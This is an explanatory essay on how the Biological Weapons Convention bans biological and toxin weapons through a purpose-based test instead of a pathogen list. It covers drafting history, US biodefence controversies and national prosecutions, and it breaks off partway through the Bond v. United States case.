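# Banning biological weapons without listing pathogens, and whether AI capabilities could be governed the same way

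## What does the Biological Weapons Convention prohibit, and why does it name no pathogen?

The Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) bans the development, production, stockpiling, acquisition and retention of biological and toxin weapons. It opened for signature on 10 April 1972 and took effect on 26 March 1975 as the first multilateral treaty to outlaw an entire category of weapons of mass destruction. None of its fifteen articles lists diseases or mentions anthrax, plague or smallpox (*Convention on the Prohibition of the Development, Production and Stockpiling*, 1972). Whether a state may hold a biological agent or toxin depends on whether it has a peaceful reason for holding that type and amount.

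People writing rules for artificial intelligence face a similar difficulty, because the dangerous abilities of next year's systems are hard to name in advance.

### The text of Article I

In Article I, each party undertakes "never in any circumstances to develop, produce, stockpile or otherwise acquire or retain" certain agents and toxins (paragraph 1) and certain weapons and equipment (paragraph 2). According to Tuzmukhamedov's *Introductory Note* to the treaty (2021), "never in any circumstances" rules out reciprocity, so a party that suffers a biological attack still may not build such weapons. The prohibited acts do not include "research" or "use", and the drafting history explains both omissions.

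The first numbered paragraph covers "microbial or other biological agents, or toxins whatever their origin or method of production". The treaty defines neither biological agents nor toxins, so the definitions here come from other sources. A biological agent is a microbe or other living or replicating entity that can cause disease or other harm in people, animals or plants. A toxin is a poisonous substance of the kind that living things produce. Goldblat (1997), in *The Biological Weapons Convention*, points out that toxins are inanimate and cannot reproduce. The words "whatever their origin or method of production" cover toxins made by chemical synthesis as well as those from living cells. Goldblat treats a 1970 World Health Organization report as authoritative. It described biological agents as those that depend for their effects on multiplying inside the target organism and are intended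 for use in war. That definition is narrower than some of the drafters intended, since the British negotiators wanted to cover locust swarms, which do not multiply inside the plants they attack.

The ban covers agents and toxins only if they are "of types and in quantities that have no justification for prophylactic ...". Type and quantity are separate tests. A vaccine maker can justify keeping a culture of the anthrax bacterium, but would struggle to justify a warehouse full of it. A strain with no conceivable medical or scientific use would fail the type test even if a laboratory held a single vial.

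The negotiators defined two of the permitted purposes fairly precisely. According to Goldblat, "prophylactic" covers medical work such as diagnosis, therapy and immunisation, while "protective" covers masks and clothing, air and water filters, detection and warning devices, and decontamination equipment. The term "protective" does not allow a state to keep biological weapons for defence, retaliation or deterrence. The negotiators never defined "other peaceful purposes" as precisely, but Goldblat assumes that it includes scientific experiments.

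The second numbered paragraph bans weapons, means of delivery and other equipment "designed to use such agents or toxins for hostile purposes or in armed ...". The test is an item's design, and the paragraph makes no exception for peaceful purposes. The phrase "hostile purposes" extends the ban to situations short of armed conflict. States disagreed early on about the word "designed". When Switzerland ratified, it reserved the right to decide for itself which items fell within the definition. The United States objected that no state should decide this alone. It read the paragraph as banning an item if its design shows that it could have no other use, or if someone intended it to be capable of the prohibited use. Goldblat comments that few pieces of equipment would meet either condition.

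Specialists call the rule in the first paragraph the general purpose criterion. Under it, an agent's lawfulness depends on whether it has a peaceful justification, not on its name. The phrase is a later label that does not appear in the treaty, so CBW Events' *1972 Biological Weapons Convention (BWC/BTWC)*, a guide from a project that compiles records on chemical and biological disarmament, refers to "what has become known as" the general purpose criterion. Tuzmukhamedov prefers "type/quantity/purpose", which is clumsier but more informative. The criterion is technology-neutral, meaning that it applies whatever organism, method or device a person uses.

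### The other articles

Articles II, III and IV apply to the items "specified in article I" rather than defining a biological weapon separately, so the same purpose test determines what a state must destroy, what it may not transfer and what it must forbid at home. The United Nations Office for Disarmament Affairs (UNODA) counts 189 states parties and four signatories that have not ratified. Kiribati became the 189th party in May 2025, according to *50 Years of the Biological Weapons Convention* (Lele, 2025).

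| Article | Obligation or right |
|---|---|
| II | Destroy existing weapons and agents, or divert them to peaceful purposes, within nine months of entry into force |
| III | Transfer them to no one, and help no state or organisation to acquire them |
| IV | Take the national measures needed to prohibit and prevent the banned activities |
| V | Consult and cooperate with other parties to solve problems |
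| VI | Complain to the UN Security Council about a suspected breach, and cooperate with any investigation it opens |
| VII | Assist a party that the Security Council finds a violation has put in danger |
| X | Exchange equipment, materials and knowledge for peaceful uses of biology |

The treaty provides for no inspectors.

### From a ban on use to a ban on possession

States first outlawed biological warfare in the Geneva Protocol, which they signed on 17 June 1925. It grew out of a League of Nations conference on the arms trade. The original proposal covered only poison gas, and Poland suggested adding biological methods. The protocol, which is barely a page long, forbids the use in war of "asphyxiating, poisonous or other gases" and of similar materials, and extends the prohibition to "bacteriological methods of warfare".

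The Protocol left states free to make and store the weapons, and even its ban on use was conditional. Zanders (2025), in *The 1925 Geneva Protocol*, explains that it works as a contract, binding the parties only "as between themselves". If one side in a war broke the agreement, the other could retaliate in kind. A party could also use the weapons against an enemy that had never joined, or against colonies and insurgent groups, which could not join because they did not count as sovereign states. Several governments made this explicit in formal reservations when they ratified, but most have since withdrawn them to avoid contradicting the later treaties.

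Attempts to go further failed for four decades. A League of Nations conference that opened in 1932 worked from a draft in which states would give up gas on condition of reciprocity, but germ warfare unconditionally. This was an early sign that governments found germ warfare easier to renounce. The conference produced no treaty. After the Second World War, negotiators included biological weapons in plans for general disarmament, and when those plans stalled, they continued to treat chemical and biological weapons together.

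Britain proposed negotiating on biological weapons separately from chemical weapons. In July 1968 Fred Mulley, the British minister responsible for disarmament, told the negotiating committee in Geneva that a new agreement on biological weapons looked achievable, while chemical weapons posed harder problems and divided opinion more. Britain submitted a working paper on 6 August 1968 and a full draft treaty on 10 July 1969. CBW Events' *July 2019 selections* (2019) reproduces the draft, which would have banned the use, production and possession of biological weapons.

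Many delegations disliked separating biological weapons from chemical ones. The Conference of the Committee on Disarmament's *Final Verbatim Record of the Four Hundred and Thirty-First Meeting* (1969) contains an exchange on the subject from 26 August. Mr Khallaf, the representative of the United Arab Republic (Egypt), argued that a treaty on biological weapons alone might weaken the Geneva Protocol and would force states to decide exactly where biological weapons end and chemical ones begin. That boundary is indeed hard to draw for toxins, which are chemicals that organisms make. Britain's Mr Porter replied that the two kinds of weapon could be told apart because only a biological weapon multiplies by itself. He said that progress on a biological treaty was already possible, and that stopping work on it would not speed up a chemical one.

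In early July 1969 the US ambassador told the committee that his government was "not clear in our own minds" about a separate biological treaty. On 25 November President Nixon renounced biological weapons and said the country would destroy its stockpile, whatever other states did. The *National Security Decision Memo* (1969), a policy paper from that month that may be a draft of the final order, directs officials to support limiting biological programmes to defensive research and development, and to prepare proposals for dealing with the British text. On 14 February 1970 the United States extended the renunciation to toxins. Goldblat counts the American decision among the factors that helped the Soviet Union, its allies and many non-aligned states to accept a separate treaty. That seems fair, though it cannot have been the only cause, since the Soviet side did not submit its own biological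 draft until March 1971.

### When the key words entered

Comparing the successive drafts shows where each part of the criterion came from. The Soviet-bloc version appears in American records as the *Communist Draft Convention on the Prohibition of the Development, Production, and Stockpiling* (1971). Then, on 5 August 1971, the United States and the Soviet Union submitted identical texts, reprinted in the Office of the Historian's *Foreign Relations, 1969-1976, Volume E-2, Documents on Arms Control, 1969-1972*. Twelve states submitted the final version on 28 September, according to CBW Events' *BWC Negotiations Chronology*.

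| Draft | Toxins | Test for agents | "Protective" | "Never in any circumstances" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Britain, 10 July 1969 | No | Types and quantities with "no independent peaceful justification" | No | Applies to use only |
| Soviet bloc, 30 March 1971 | Yes | Types and quantities "not designed for" preventing disease or other peaceful purposes | No | No |
| United States and Soviet bloc, 5 August 1971 | Yes | Types and quantities with "no justification" for peaceful purposes | No | No |
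| Final text, 28 September 1971 | Yes, whatever their origin | As in August | Yes | Applies to developing, acquiring and keeping |

The phrase "of types and in quantities" therefore goes back at least to the British draft of July 1969. According to Hansard (1971), the official record of British parliamentary debates, the minister Joseph Godber told Parliament in November 1971 that the finished treaty covered much the same ground as the British text but stemmed directly from the Soviet redraft. That may well be true of the treaty as a whole, but the central clause has more mixed origins. The Soviet draft referred to what the agents were "designed for", whereas the August text went back to the British idea of justification. Under a test of justification, the holder needs a reason that others can examine, whereas a test of design focuses on what the holder intended.

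Negotiators added toxins to the ban later than the other agents it covers. Hansard's *Geneva Disarmament Committee Draft Treaty* records that when a member of Parliament asked whether Britain would accept an amendment on toxins, the minister George Thomson answered that the draft dealt only with biological methods of warfare. The Soviet text included toxins by March 1971, a year after the United States renounced them. Negotiators added the words that extend the ban to toxins from any source only in the last weeks.

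The word "protective" also entered the text between 5 August and 28 September 1971, but the concern behind it dated from August 1969, when Alva Myrdal of Sweden questioned whether the British draft left states free to develop defences. Porter told the committee that Britain had reworded the clause to allow passive defence, particularly vaccines, and that the exception had to be strictly limited to measures that make an attack on a state's own population less effective. Once the final text named protection separately, an army testing gas masks no longer had to argue that military defence was a "peaceful" activity.

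In the British draft, the phrase "never in any circumstances" qualified a ban on use. Sweden and others thought that ban redundant beside the Geneva Protocol, and the August 1971 drafts left it out. Britain's ambassador, Henry Hainworth, objected on 10 August that states with reservations to the Protocol would then keep a legal right to retaliate with biological weapons, and that this could make other parties suspicious of innocent work. Negotiators did not restore the ban on use, but they brought back the phrase and applied it to developing and keeping the weapons. A state that may never possess a weapon cannot lawfully use one. Review conferences, the periodic meetings at which the parties assess the treaty, have since confirmed that use violates Article I.

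The duty to assist victims in Article VII has a similar history. The Trench's *Meaning of Emergency Assistance* (2018) traces it to the British paper of 1968 and notes that it was dropped from the draft, then restored near the end. Britain's proposed ban on research aimed at weapons production was dropped and never restored. Goldblat suggests this may be partly because civilian and military research are hard to distinguish at that stage. The General Assembly commended the finished text on 16 December 1971, by 110 votes to none with one abstention.

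### Why there is no list

The plainest reason the Convention names no pathogen is that biology is dual use, so the same material, tool or knowledge can serve peaceful and hostile ends. The bacterium that a weapons programme would grow is the one that a vaccine laboratory needs. PreventionWeb's *Biological Agents* concludes that "no purely scientific definition of prohibited items is possible", because the material alone does not show what it is for. A treaty that banned named organisms outright would have stopped research on the diseases that most need it. To avoid that, the drafters would have had to exempt peaceful work on each organism, so the ban would still have depended on purpose.

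A cheat could also see what a closed list leaves out. The negotiators had a similar problem with a list of harms. Britain's first draft covered death or disease, caused by infection or infestation, in people, animals or crops. Less than seven weeks later, Porter proposed adding "damage", because Colorado beetles or locusts could ruin a harvest by damaging plants without killing them outright. He also invited colleagues to report other loopholes. The 1972 treaty drops the list of harms altogether. Since a short list of harms proved incomplete so quickly, a list of species would hardly have done better.

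A list of pathogens would also have gone out of date. The Geneva Protocol's wording was already somewhat dated, since "bacteriological" describes only part of the field, though Goldblat notes that readers now take it to cover viruses too. In 1969 the UN Secretary-General urged states to affirm that the Protocol applied to all agents "which now exist or which may be developed in the future". The preamble to the British draft of that year warned that advancing science would increase the risk of biological warfare. States would have had to amend a list whenever biology produced a new agent, and because an amendment under Article XI binds only the states that accept it, different parties could have been bound by different lists.

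The one real advantage of a list is that two people reading it will usually agree on what it contains. Article I lacks that certainty. It sets no limit on how much of an agent a vaccine programme may hold, and the parties have never agreed on one. The treaty also does not require them to declare what they have. Goldblat concludes that the requirement of justification "does not carry sufficient weight", because a state can produce large amounts of a dangerous agent and call the purpose peaceful, while others have no common standard for showing that the amount is too great.

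## How does one tell a peaceful laboratory from a weapons programme?

Article I names no organism, so anyone applying it has to ask about the holder as well as the agent. The questions run roughly in this order:

1. Which agent or toxin does the holder have, and which strain of it?
2. How much is there?
3. What does the holder say it is for?
4. Does that purpose require this type of agent?
5. Does it require this much?

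The treaty bans the material if the purpose is not peaceful, or if the answer to either of the last two questions is no. A separate question is whether the holder has weapons or delivery equipment designed for the hostile use of such agents. The holder's reasons for having those items should not matter.

A government defending a suspicious stockpile might argue that because Article I covers agents with "no justification", any justification will do, however thin. International law counts against that reading, because it requires states to interpret treaties in good faith and in light of their object. So does the rule that the justification must fit both the type and the quantity of the agent.

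Whoever holds a biological agent is responsible for justifying it, since they know what the work is for. In practice, the burden of proof often shifts to the accuser. A state that complains to the Security Council must supply "all possible evidence" of a breach, and Goldblat notes that few states have the means to collect it.

There is a case for not adding a fixed quantity limit to the treaty. The Harvard Sussex Program, a research group on chemical and biological weapons, drafted a separate treaty that would make work on such weapons an international crime. Its *Commentary to the Draft Convention* explains that the draft sets no minimum amount because a threshold would create a "safe harbor" for anyone who kept production just below it.

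### The same organism in three places

Suppose that a diagnostic laboratory, a vaccine plant and a military unit all hold the anthrax bacterium.

| Holder | Purpose that could justify it | Amount that fits | Discovery that would change the verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic laboratory | Identifying infections | Small reference samples | Bulk cultures that no test requires |
| Vaccine plant | Immunisation | Large cultures, in line with vaccine output | Stored bacteria that vaccine production does not explain |
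| Military unit | Testing masks and detectors | Small samples | Munitions, filling machinery or a stock kept for retaliation |

A vaccine plant may well hold far more of a pathogen than an army does. Enemark points out in *United States biodefense, international law, and the problem of intent* (2006) that making vaccine for thousands of people means growing a pathogen in large quantities. An inspector would compare the amount grown with the number of doses leaving the plant, and would ask about any strain that the vaccine does not use. A military unit's work can also be legitimate, since an army may need small amounts of an agent to develop protective equipment, but keeping even a small amount as a deterrent is prohibited.

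Some features that look suspicious are weak evidence of a weapons programme. In 1993 the US Armed Forces Medical Intelligence Center drew up about forty contrasts between a weapons facility and a legitimate one, which Leitenberg reprints in *The Question of Offensive/Defensive Distinctions in Biological Weapons Related Research*. Several are useful evidence, such as that a weapons plant has machinery for filling munitions instead of bottles, sells no product, and uses raw materials in a way that does not match its output. But the list also includes military funding, tight security and work on dangerous strains, which would also describe an army laboratory developing vaccines. Leitenberg thinks the list separates weapons plants from commercial sites reasonably well, but separating them from biodefence laboratories is harder. He also warns against relying on any single indicator, since the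 US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention certainly holds pathogens that do not occur locally, and probably keeps them under high security.

### Purpose, intent and capability

Arguments about the treaty often confuse the purpose of an activity, the intent of a person and the capability of a facility. Purpose is what the work is for, and outsiders can test claims about it by checking the type and quantity of agent. Intent is what an individual has in mind, which can differ from the purpose of the work. For example, a technician at a legitimate vaccine plant may plan to steal a culture. A junior scientist in a weapons programme may believe that she is helping to make vaccines. Under the Harvard Sussex draft, she could defend herself by showing that she "reasonably believed" her work was lawful, but the programme would still violate the BWC.

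Capability is what a facility could do if someone chose to misuse it. In 2002 the US official John Bolton accused Cuba of limited offensive research. Secretary of State Colin Powell then said that the US government had not claimed Cuba had weapons, only the "capacity and capability" for such research. Leitenberg objects that this description would probably fit every country in Europe. Any modern vaccine industry has some capability, so a rule against capability would ban the industry.

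Many specialists nevertheless describe the treaty as resting on intent, and Leitenberg was among the first to use the word this way. In 1970, at a Stockholm peace research institute, he studied whether one could tell offensive from defensive research. He concluded that it was perhaps possible, but the answer depended largely on what one already knew or suspected about the national programme behind the research. He called this the programme's "intent". He now concedes that the reasoning was circular, because observers judged the programme by its research and the research by the programme.

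A German case shows how easily defensive research can be mistaken for weapons work. In June 2001 a campaign group, the Sunshine Project, accused the German army's medical laboratories of crossing into offensive work, partly because they held a strain of the tularaemia bacterium with added resistance to antibiotics. According to Leitenberg, the strain came from a Swedish defence laboratory, where scientists had used the resistance genes as markers, a routine way to pick out modified bacteria. The antibiotics were not the preferred treatments for the disease. The group later accepted that the army had no aggressive intention, though it still wanted the bacteria destroyed. The type of agent was a fair reason to question the work, but answering that question required knowing why the bacteria had been modified.

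### The American projects revealed in 2001

*U.S. Germ Warfare Research Pushes Treaty Limits* (Miller, Engelberg and Broad, 2001), published in the *New York Times* on 4 September, disclosed three secret American projects. Five years later, Enemark could find no public source on them besides these reporters' work.

The Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) ran the first, Clear Vision, from 1997 to 2000. It had reports that at least one country was trying to buy a Soviet bomblet, a miniature bomb that releases germs as a mist. When its spies could not obtain one, the agency commissioned a replica and tested how well it dispersed a harmless substitute for the germs. Intelligence officials said the device lacked a fuse and other parts and could not have worked as a weapon.

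In the second project, called Bacchus, a Pentagon agency assembled a small germ factory in the Nevada desert from commercially available materials, to see whether a terrorist could do the same unnoticed. It too produced only a harmless substitute, about two pounds. The third, called Jefferson, was a plan to recreate a strain of anthrax that Russian scientists had described in a journal in 1997. The strain resisted Russia's vaccine in hamsters, and the Pentagon wanted to know whether it would also resist the American one. Russia had promised a sample but never sent it.

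The government defended all three. Pentagon spokeswoman Victoria Clarke said the United States had complied with the treaty in all instances (International Information Programs, *U.S. Meeting Biological Treaty Obligations, Defense Says*, 2001). When a reporter asked her whether the country had made bomblets, she referred the question to the CIA (transcript in FAS, *September 2001 News*, 2001). The White House called the research purely defensive (RFE/RL, 2001).

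Clear Vision is the hardest to defend, because the paragraph on delivery equipment has no exception for protective work. Enemark argues that "designed" refers to how an object is engineered, whatever its user intends. A rifle used to stir paint, he writes, is still designed to fire bullets. On this reading, a state may not keep a biological bomb even in a museum. CIA and White House lawyers disagreed and approved the project because its aim was defensive. After the tests, officials argued about it again. Miller and colleagues quote one of them as saying "a bomb is a bomb is a bomb", but the officials reached no consensus.

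Both sides could cite James Leonard, who led the American team that negotiated the treaty. According to Enemark, Leonard explained that the drafters never meant to allow delivery devices for defence, because states could then build every component of a weapon in the name of defence. But Leonard told the *Times* that the secret work, as described to him, was "foolish, but not illegal", and that research on munitions could be justified in some cases.

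The strict reading fits the text better because the exception is missing. A complete replica of a germ bomb would seem to meet even the definition that the United States had urged on Switzerland. The government's best argument is probably that its device had no fuse, since the treaty does not specify how complete a device must be to count as a weapon. The BWC Ad Hoc Group, which negotiated over a protocol to strengthen the treaty, did not agree on an answer either. Its draft definition of delivery equipment left a phrase about "special design features" in square brackets.

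Bacchus passes the test for agents fairly easily because it used a harmless organism in a modest quantity. Enemark suggests that the factory might still count as equipment designed to use biological agents for hostile purposes. That seems a stretch, because the factory made agents and had no means of using them on anyone. Jefferson was the only one of the three to involve a dangerous organism, yet Enemark thinks it came closest to being permissible. The plan called for a gram or less, and the strain already existed elsewhere, so testing a vaccine against it was a plausible protective purpose.

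None of the US projects appeared in the yearly reports that parties exchange as confidence-building measures. Miller and colleagues found that even the Clinton White House had not known their full scope. Tucker argues in *Biological Threat Assessment* (2004) that the United States would almost certainly have accused Iran of a violation if Iran had done the same work in secret. Brugger reports in *International Reaction to Secret U.S. Bio-Weapons Research Muted* that other governments said little at the time.

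### Making an agent in order to defend against it

The dispute over these projects is part of a wider one about threat assessment, in which defence laboratories study or build what an attacker might use. American policy on this became more permissive over three decades. Nixon's order of November 1969 allowed research into "offensive aspects" of biological agents where defence required it, but did not say what that included. In December 1975 the national security adviser Brent Scowcroft issued guidelines that allowed "vulnerability studies" but, as Tucker notes, did not authorise anyone to create new pathogens or weapons techniques. In 1989 the commander of the US Army's infectious disease institute, David Huxsoll, told the Senate that the treaty prohibited research to make microbes more virulent or easier to spread.

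By 2004 the government was setting up the National Biodefense Analysis and Countermeasures Center (NBACC) to study such questions. Its deputy director, George Korch, summarised the work in a presentation as "Acquire, Grow, Modify, Store, Stabilize, Package, Disperse". Enemark observes that an offensive programme would use the same words. The 2019 paper *U.S. Threat Assessment Process and Oversight of Biological Research at NBACC* attributes the controversy partly to how little the public knows about how officials choose research, and partly to widely differing estimates of the harm that research could cause.

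Supporters say defenders need to know which threats are real. In *Biological threat characterization research*, Petro and Carus (2005) call this research a critical component of national biodefence, because policymakers ideally use threat assessments to decide which countermeasures to develop and buy first. The Bush administration also hoped to shorten the time between discovering a new threat and having a drug or vaccine for it.

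Tucker doubts that the work achieves this. Scientists who invent hypothetical pathogens have to guess what an enemy would make, and they tend to assume that the enemy thinks as they do. A trusted insider could smuggle out a new strain in a vial. Foreign governments cannot be sure of American intentions, so they react to American capabilities and may start similar programmes, which leaves everyone less safe.

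Much of this disagreement depends on whether the threat already exists. Colonel Gerald Parker, who directed the Department of Homeland Security's threat analysis programme, said that NBACC would not enhance pathogens for "what-if" studies, but might have to examine an enhancement if validated information suggested that someone else had made it. The historian Susan Wright, whom Enemark quotes, argues similarly from the treaty that there is no reasonable justification for developing the organism without evidence of a threat.

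Work at Saint Louis University in 2003 shows how easily a project can cross that line. Government-funded scientists repeated a published Australian experiment that had made mousepox more virulent, and found that a combination of drugs could treat it in mice. They later applied the technique for increasing virulence to cowpox, which infects people. The mousepox work tested a defence against something that already existed, while the cowpox work created a hazard to learn how easily this could be done. The protective value of the cowpox work is much harder to see.

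The treaty does not settle such cases, because it bans development but does not mention research. The *Commentary to the Draft Convention* quotes the scholar Nicholas Sims, who says that separating the two requires "a suspension of disbelief". Wright's test is more useful than that distinction because it relies on evidence that others could in principle check. But the evidence usually comes from intelligence agencies, which rarely want to show it.

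### Police, crops and materials

Suppose a police force wants a toxin that knocks people out without killing them. The later Chemical Weapons Convention lists law enforcement, including riot control, among its permitted purposes, but the BWC does not. Both treaties can apply to a toxin, and permission under one does not remove the duty under the other.

The police would therefore have to argue that subduing people is one of the "other peaceful purposes", which the treaty leaves undefined. The Chemical Weapons Convention gives some reason to doubt that argument, because it lists law enforcement separately from "other peaceful purposes". But negotiators wrote it two decades later, so it cannot settle what the 1972 text meant. Even if policing qualifies, the force would still have to justify the quantity, and it could not use delivery devices designed for hostile purposes or armed conflict.

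Attacks on crops are a clearer case. A plant breeder may keep a wheat fungus to develop resistant varieties, while a state that stores the same fungus to ruin a neighbour's harvest has no peaceful justification. The status of insects is less clear. After Cuba accused the United States in 1996 of spreading a crop pest from aircraft, Denmark and the Netherlands said the treaty does not cover insects, according to Bijl, Cürük and Ding in *The INTENT Framework*. The purpose test cannot resolve that disagreement, because it applies only once the parties agree that something is a biological agent.

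Microbes that damage materials raise the same problem. An organism that breaks down oil could clean up a spill or spoil an enemy's fuel. The usual definitions of a biological agent mention only harm to people, animals and plants, but Article I names no targets. Scowcroft's guidelines listed the protection of "matériel" from biological agents as a permitted activity, which suggests that American officials thought such agents could threaten equipment. Khotcholava (2026), in *Strengthening the Biological Weapons Convention to address the biothreat spectrum*, likewise counts agriculture and materiel among the things now under threat. If Article I does cover these microbes, the usual questions about type, quantity and purpose apply to them.

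### Can "protective" justify anything?

Critics of the criterion argue that a determined government can describe almost any biological work as protective. The Soviet Union and Iraq both said their weapons programmes were defensive. Even a vaccine is ambiguous, since an army planning to spread a disease would want to immunise its own soldiers first. In 1984 the legal scholar Richard Falk complained that a distinction based only on intent "invited and concealed abuse", in Leitenberg's summary. A Pentagon official replied that a better definition would be extremely difficult, if not impossible, to write.

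Leitenberg argues that production, quantities and weapons still distinguish a weapons programme from a peaceful laboratory when research does not. A stockpile far larger than any vaccine programme could use is strong evidence of a breach. A small stock proves much less because, as Goldblat points out, a state that has developed an agent can quickly produce a lot of it.

Delivery equipment is even better evidence of a weapons programme. No vaccine or detector requires a germ bomb, and the treaty makes no exception that would allow one. Clear Vision mattered so much because, if a state may build bombs to study them, even the clearest rule in Article I is open to dispute over purpose.

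Secrecy is the weakest of the signs, because governments have honest reasons to hide gaps in their defences and companies protect their processes. But what they hide matters. In 2002 a group of non-governmental organisations proposed that states could keep the results of biodefence work confidential, but should not conceal what types of work they do or where. Tucker would go further and have the United States declare every project, including classified ones, while leaving out technical details that could help an attacker. Under either rule, failing to declare a project would be more suspicious than withholding its results.

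Two recent proposals try to make such signs more systematic. Giordano (2025), in *Biotechnologies and the Treaty Gap*, argues that the criterion is so broad that disputes now become arguments over interpretation, and wants the parties to agree on indicators of suspicious process and scale. Bijl and colleagues would score facilities on technical risk, executive oversight, negligence and transparency, then use the average to place each one in a tier from 1 (lowest risk) to 4. A Tier 4 rating could trigger an investigation without proof of hostile intent.

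The scheme would at least make holders explain how much they store. But it infers risk partly from poor safety practice, and on that measure a disciplined weapons programme with excellent safety committees and records could look less risky than a badly funded public laboratory with neither. Because the scheme averages scores, good marks for oversight could also offset an unjustified stock of a dangerous agent. It would also need trained auditors and agreed standards, which the BWC currently lacks.

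## How do national laws and courts apply a purpose-based ban?

The BWC binds only states, so a prosecutor cannot charge anyone with breaking it. A private individual who grows a pathogen commits a crime only if national law prohibits it. Article IV therefore requires each party to "prohibit and prevent" the banned activities on its own territory and anywhere else under its jurisdiction or control.

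Article IV leaves the means to each government. *Preventing Biological Weapons Proliferation* (Smith, Brockmann and Bromley, 2026) includes legislation, regulations, codes of conduct and good practices among the possible measures. But the article's requirement to "prevent" the banned activity is demanding. According to the University of Bradford's *Background Brief 4*, the European Union has argued that Article IV creates an obligation of result, which would mean that a state has to stop the activity, not merely pass a law against it.

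In April 2004, UN Security Council Resolution 1540 added a second duty by requiring all states to adopt and enforce laws that stop non-state actors from making, acquiring, possessing, transporting, transferring or using nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. It applies even to states outside the BWC, such as Israel and Djibouti. A Council committee monitors progress, and its mandate runs until November 2032, according to WorldECR's *Resolution 1540 renewal ‘shows Security Council flexibility’* (2022).

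It is hard to say how many states have complied with the resolution. *Recent Developments in the National Implementation of Biological Weapons Convention* (De Vries, 2023) finds a clear increase in criminal laws on biological weapons that coincides with the resolution. The most recent worldwide figure, from UNODA's *1540er Issue #4* (2026), is that 157 UN member states have named a national contact point for the resolution. This figure does not show how many have passed criminal laws, which is much harder than naming an official. The same newsletter reports that six of the eleven members of the Association of Southeast Asian Nations have export control legislation, which is only one part of what the resolution requires. The committee has begun updating its country-by-country records for a review in 2027.

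### Two statutes that copy the treaty

Britain passed the *Biological Weapons Act 1974* more than a year before the treaty took effect. The Act forbids anyone to develop, produce, stockpile, acquire or retain an agent or toxin "of a type and in a quantity that has no justification" for peaceful purposes. A second clause repeats the treaty's ban on weapons and delivery equipment. The maximum sentence is life imprisonment.

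The United States joined the BWC in 1975 but had no matching criminal law until 1990, when President George H. W. Bush signed the Biological Weapons Anti-Terrorism Act of 1989. The Act's main offence, in section 175(a) of the federal criminal code (title 18 of the United States Code), is to knowingly develop, produce, acquire or possess a biological agent, toxin or delivery system "for use as a weapon". The statute adopts the treaty's test in its definition of that phrase, which includes any purpose other than a prophylactic, protective, "bona fide research" or other peaceful one.

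In 2001 the USA PATRIOT Act added a lesser offence, section 175(b). It covers knowingly possessing an agent, toxin or delivery system of a type or in a quantity that a peaceful purpose does not reasonably justify "under the circumstances". Under this section, prosecutors do not have to show that the holder wanted a weapon.

| | British Act, section 1(1)(a) | US section 175(a) | US section 175(b) |
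|---|---|---|---|
| State of mind in the text | None stated | Knowingly | Knowingly |
| Test | Type and quantity with no peaceful justification | Held for use as a weapon, meaning for a purpose that is not peaceful | Type or quantity not reasonably justified by a peaceful purpose |
| Maximum sentence | Life | Life | Ten years |

The British Act keeps the treaty's "and" between type and quantity, so a defendant with far too much of an ordinary vaccine strain might argue that the type, at least, was justified. Section 175(b) rules out that argument by using "or" instead, and its word "reasonably" also excludes very thin justifications.

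American law is also clearer about what counts as an agent. The British Act defines a biological agent as "any microbial or other biological agent", which is almost circular. Section 178 of the American code covers microorganisms and infectious substances that harm people, animals or plants, or that spoil equipment, supplies or "material of any kind". Oil-eating microbes therefore count as biological agents in American courts, while Article I leaves their status open.

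Britain and the United States both extended their laws to conduct abroad. Since 2001 the British Act has covered British nationals and companies wherever they act, and the American section 175 covers offences overseas by or against Americans. The British amendments also made it an offence to transfer an agent that is likely to end up in non-peaceful use if the supplier "knows or has reason to believe" this. A culture collection that ignores an obviously false order form could commit this offence even if it did not share the buyer's aims.

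A more cautious legislature can require proof of hostility. Under Ireland's *Biological Weapons Act 2011* (Law Reform Commission, 2011), a person who develops or produces an agent commits the offence only by doing so knowingly "for a hostile purpose". For stockpiling or possession, it is enough to be reckless about whether the agent has such a purpose. This wording protects an innocent scientist more than the British Act does, but it also gives more protection to someone who keeps a large stock without explaining it.

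Krasny (2024) argues in *The Biological Weapons Convention: Challenges and Opportunities* that the treaty's words "no justification" denote intent, which prosecutors find hard to prove without conduct such as searching the dark web for toxins. That is probably true of most prosecutions, but a legislature can instead define the offence by the type or quantity of the material, as the US Congress did in 18 U.S.C. § 175(b).

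### Is suicide a peaceful purpose?

In February 2015 police in Greater Manchester arrested a 16-year-old boy who had tried to buy 10 milligrams of abrin, a plant toxin, on the dark web. Prosecutors charged him with attempting to breach the 1974 Act. His lawyers asked the court to drop the charges, arguing that he wanted the toxin to kill himself and that this was a peaceful purpose.

The judge, Khalid Jamil Qureshi, refused. He reasoned that suicide is by definition an act of violence, according to Arms Control Law's *On suicide, riot control and ‘other peaceful purposes’ under the BTWC* (2015). He took "peaceful" to mean non-violent, whereas the treaty's negotiators were thinking of war and armed conflict.

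If "peaceful" means non-violent, as the judge read it, police forces that carry pepper spray would be breaking the law, because the spray contains a toxin and police use it to subdue people by force. The ruling binds no other country, and a trial judge's remark carries limited weight even in England. Still, Arms Control Law raises a reasonable worry that national courts could gradually give the same treaty words different meanings.

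An American jury heard a similar defence in the case of Jeff Levenderis, an Ohio man who had made ricin, a toxin from castor beans, and kept it in a freezer. He told investigators that he had planned to use it to kill himself. The jury convicted him under section 175(a) in 2014, and a federal appeals court upheld the verdict in United States v. Levenderis (2015). The jurors may have convicted him because they disbelieved him, so the verdict is weaker evidence of what "peaceful" means than the British judge's ruling.

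Neither case depended on how much toxin the defendant had or wanted. Quantity matters most when someone, such as a researcher or a manufacturer, has a plausible reason to hold some of an agent but not that much. Neither defendant had a plausible reason to hold any.

### Bond v. United States

The most important judgment on a purpose-based weapons law concerns chemicals. Carol Anne Bond, a microbiologist in Pennsylvania, learned that her closest friend was pregnant by Bond's husband. Bond took one toxic compound from her employer, a chemical company, and ordered another online. Over several months in 2006 and 2007, she went to the friend's home at least 24 times and spread the chemicals on the car door, mailbox and doorknob. The friend usually noticed them, and her only injury was a minor burn on the thumb.

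Federal prosecutors charged Bond with possessing and using a chemical weapon. The statute, section 229 of title 18, implements the Chemical Weapons Convention and has much the same structure as the biological law. It treats any toxic chemical as a chemical weapon unless the holder has a permitted purpose. A toxic chemical is one that can cause death, temporary incapacitation or permanent harm to people or animals. Bond wanted revenge on a former friend, which is not a permitted purpose. She pleaded guilty but kept her right to appeal, and was sentenced to six years in prison.

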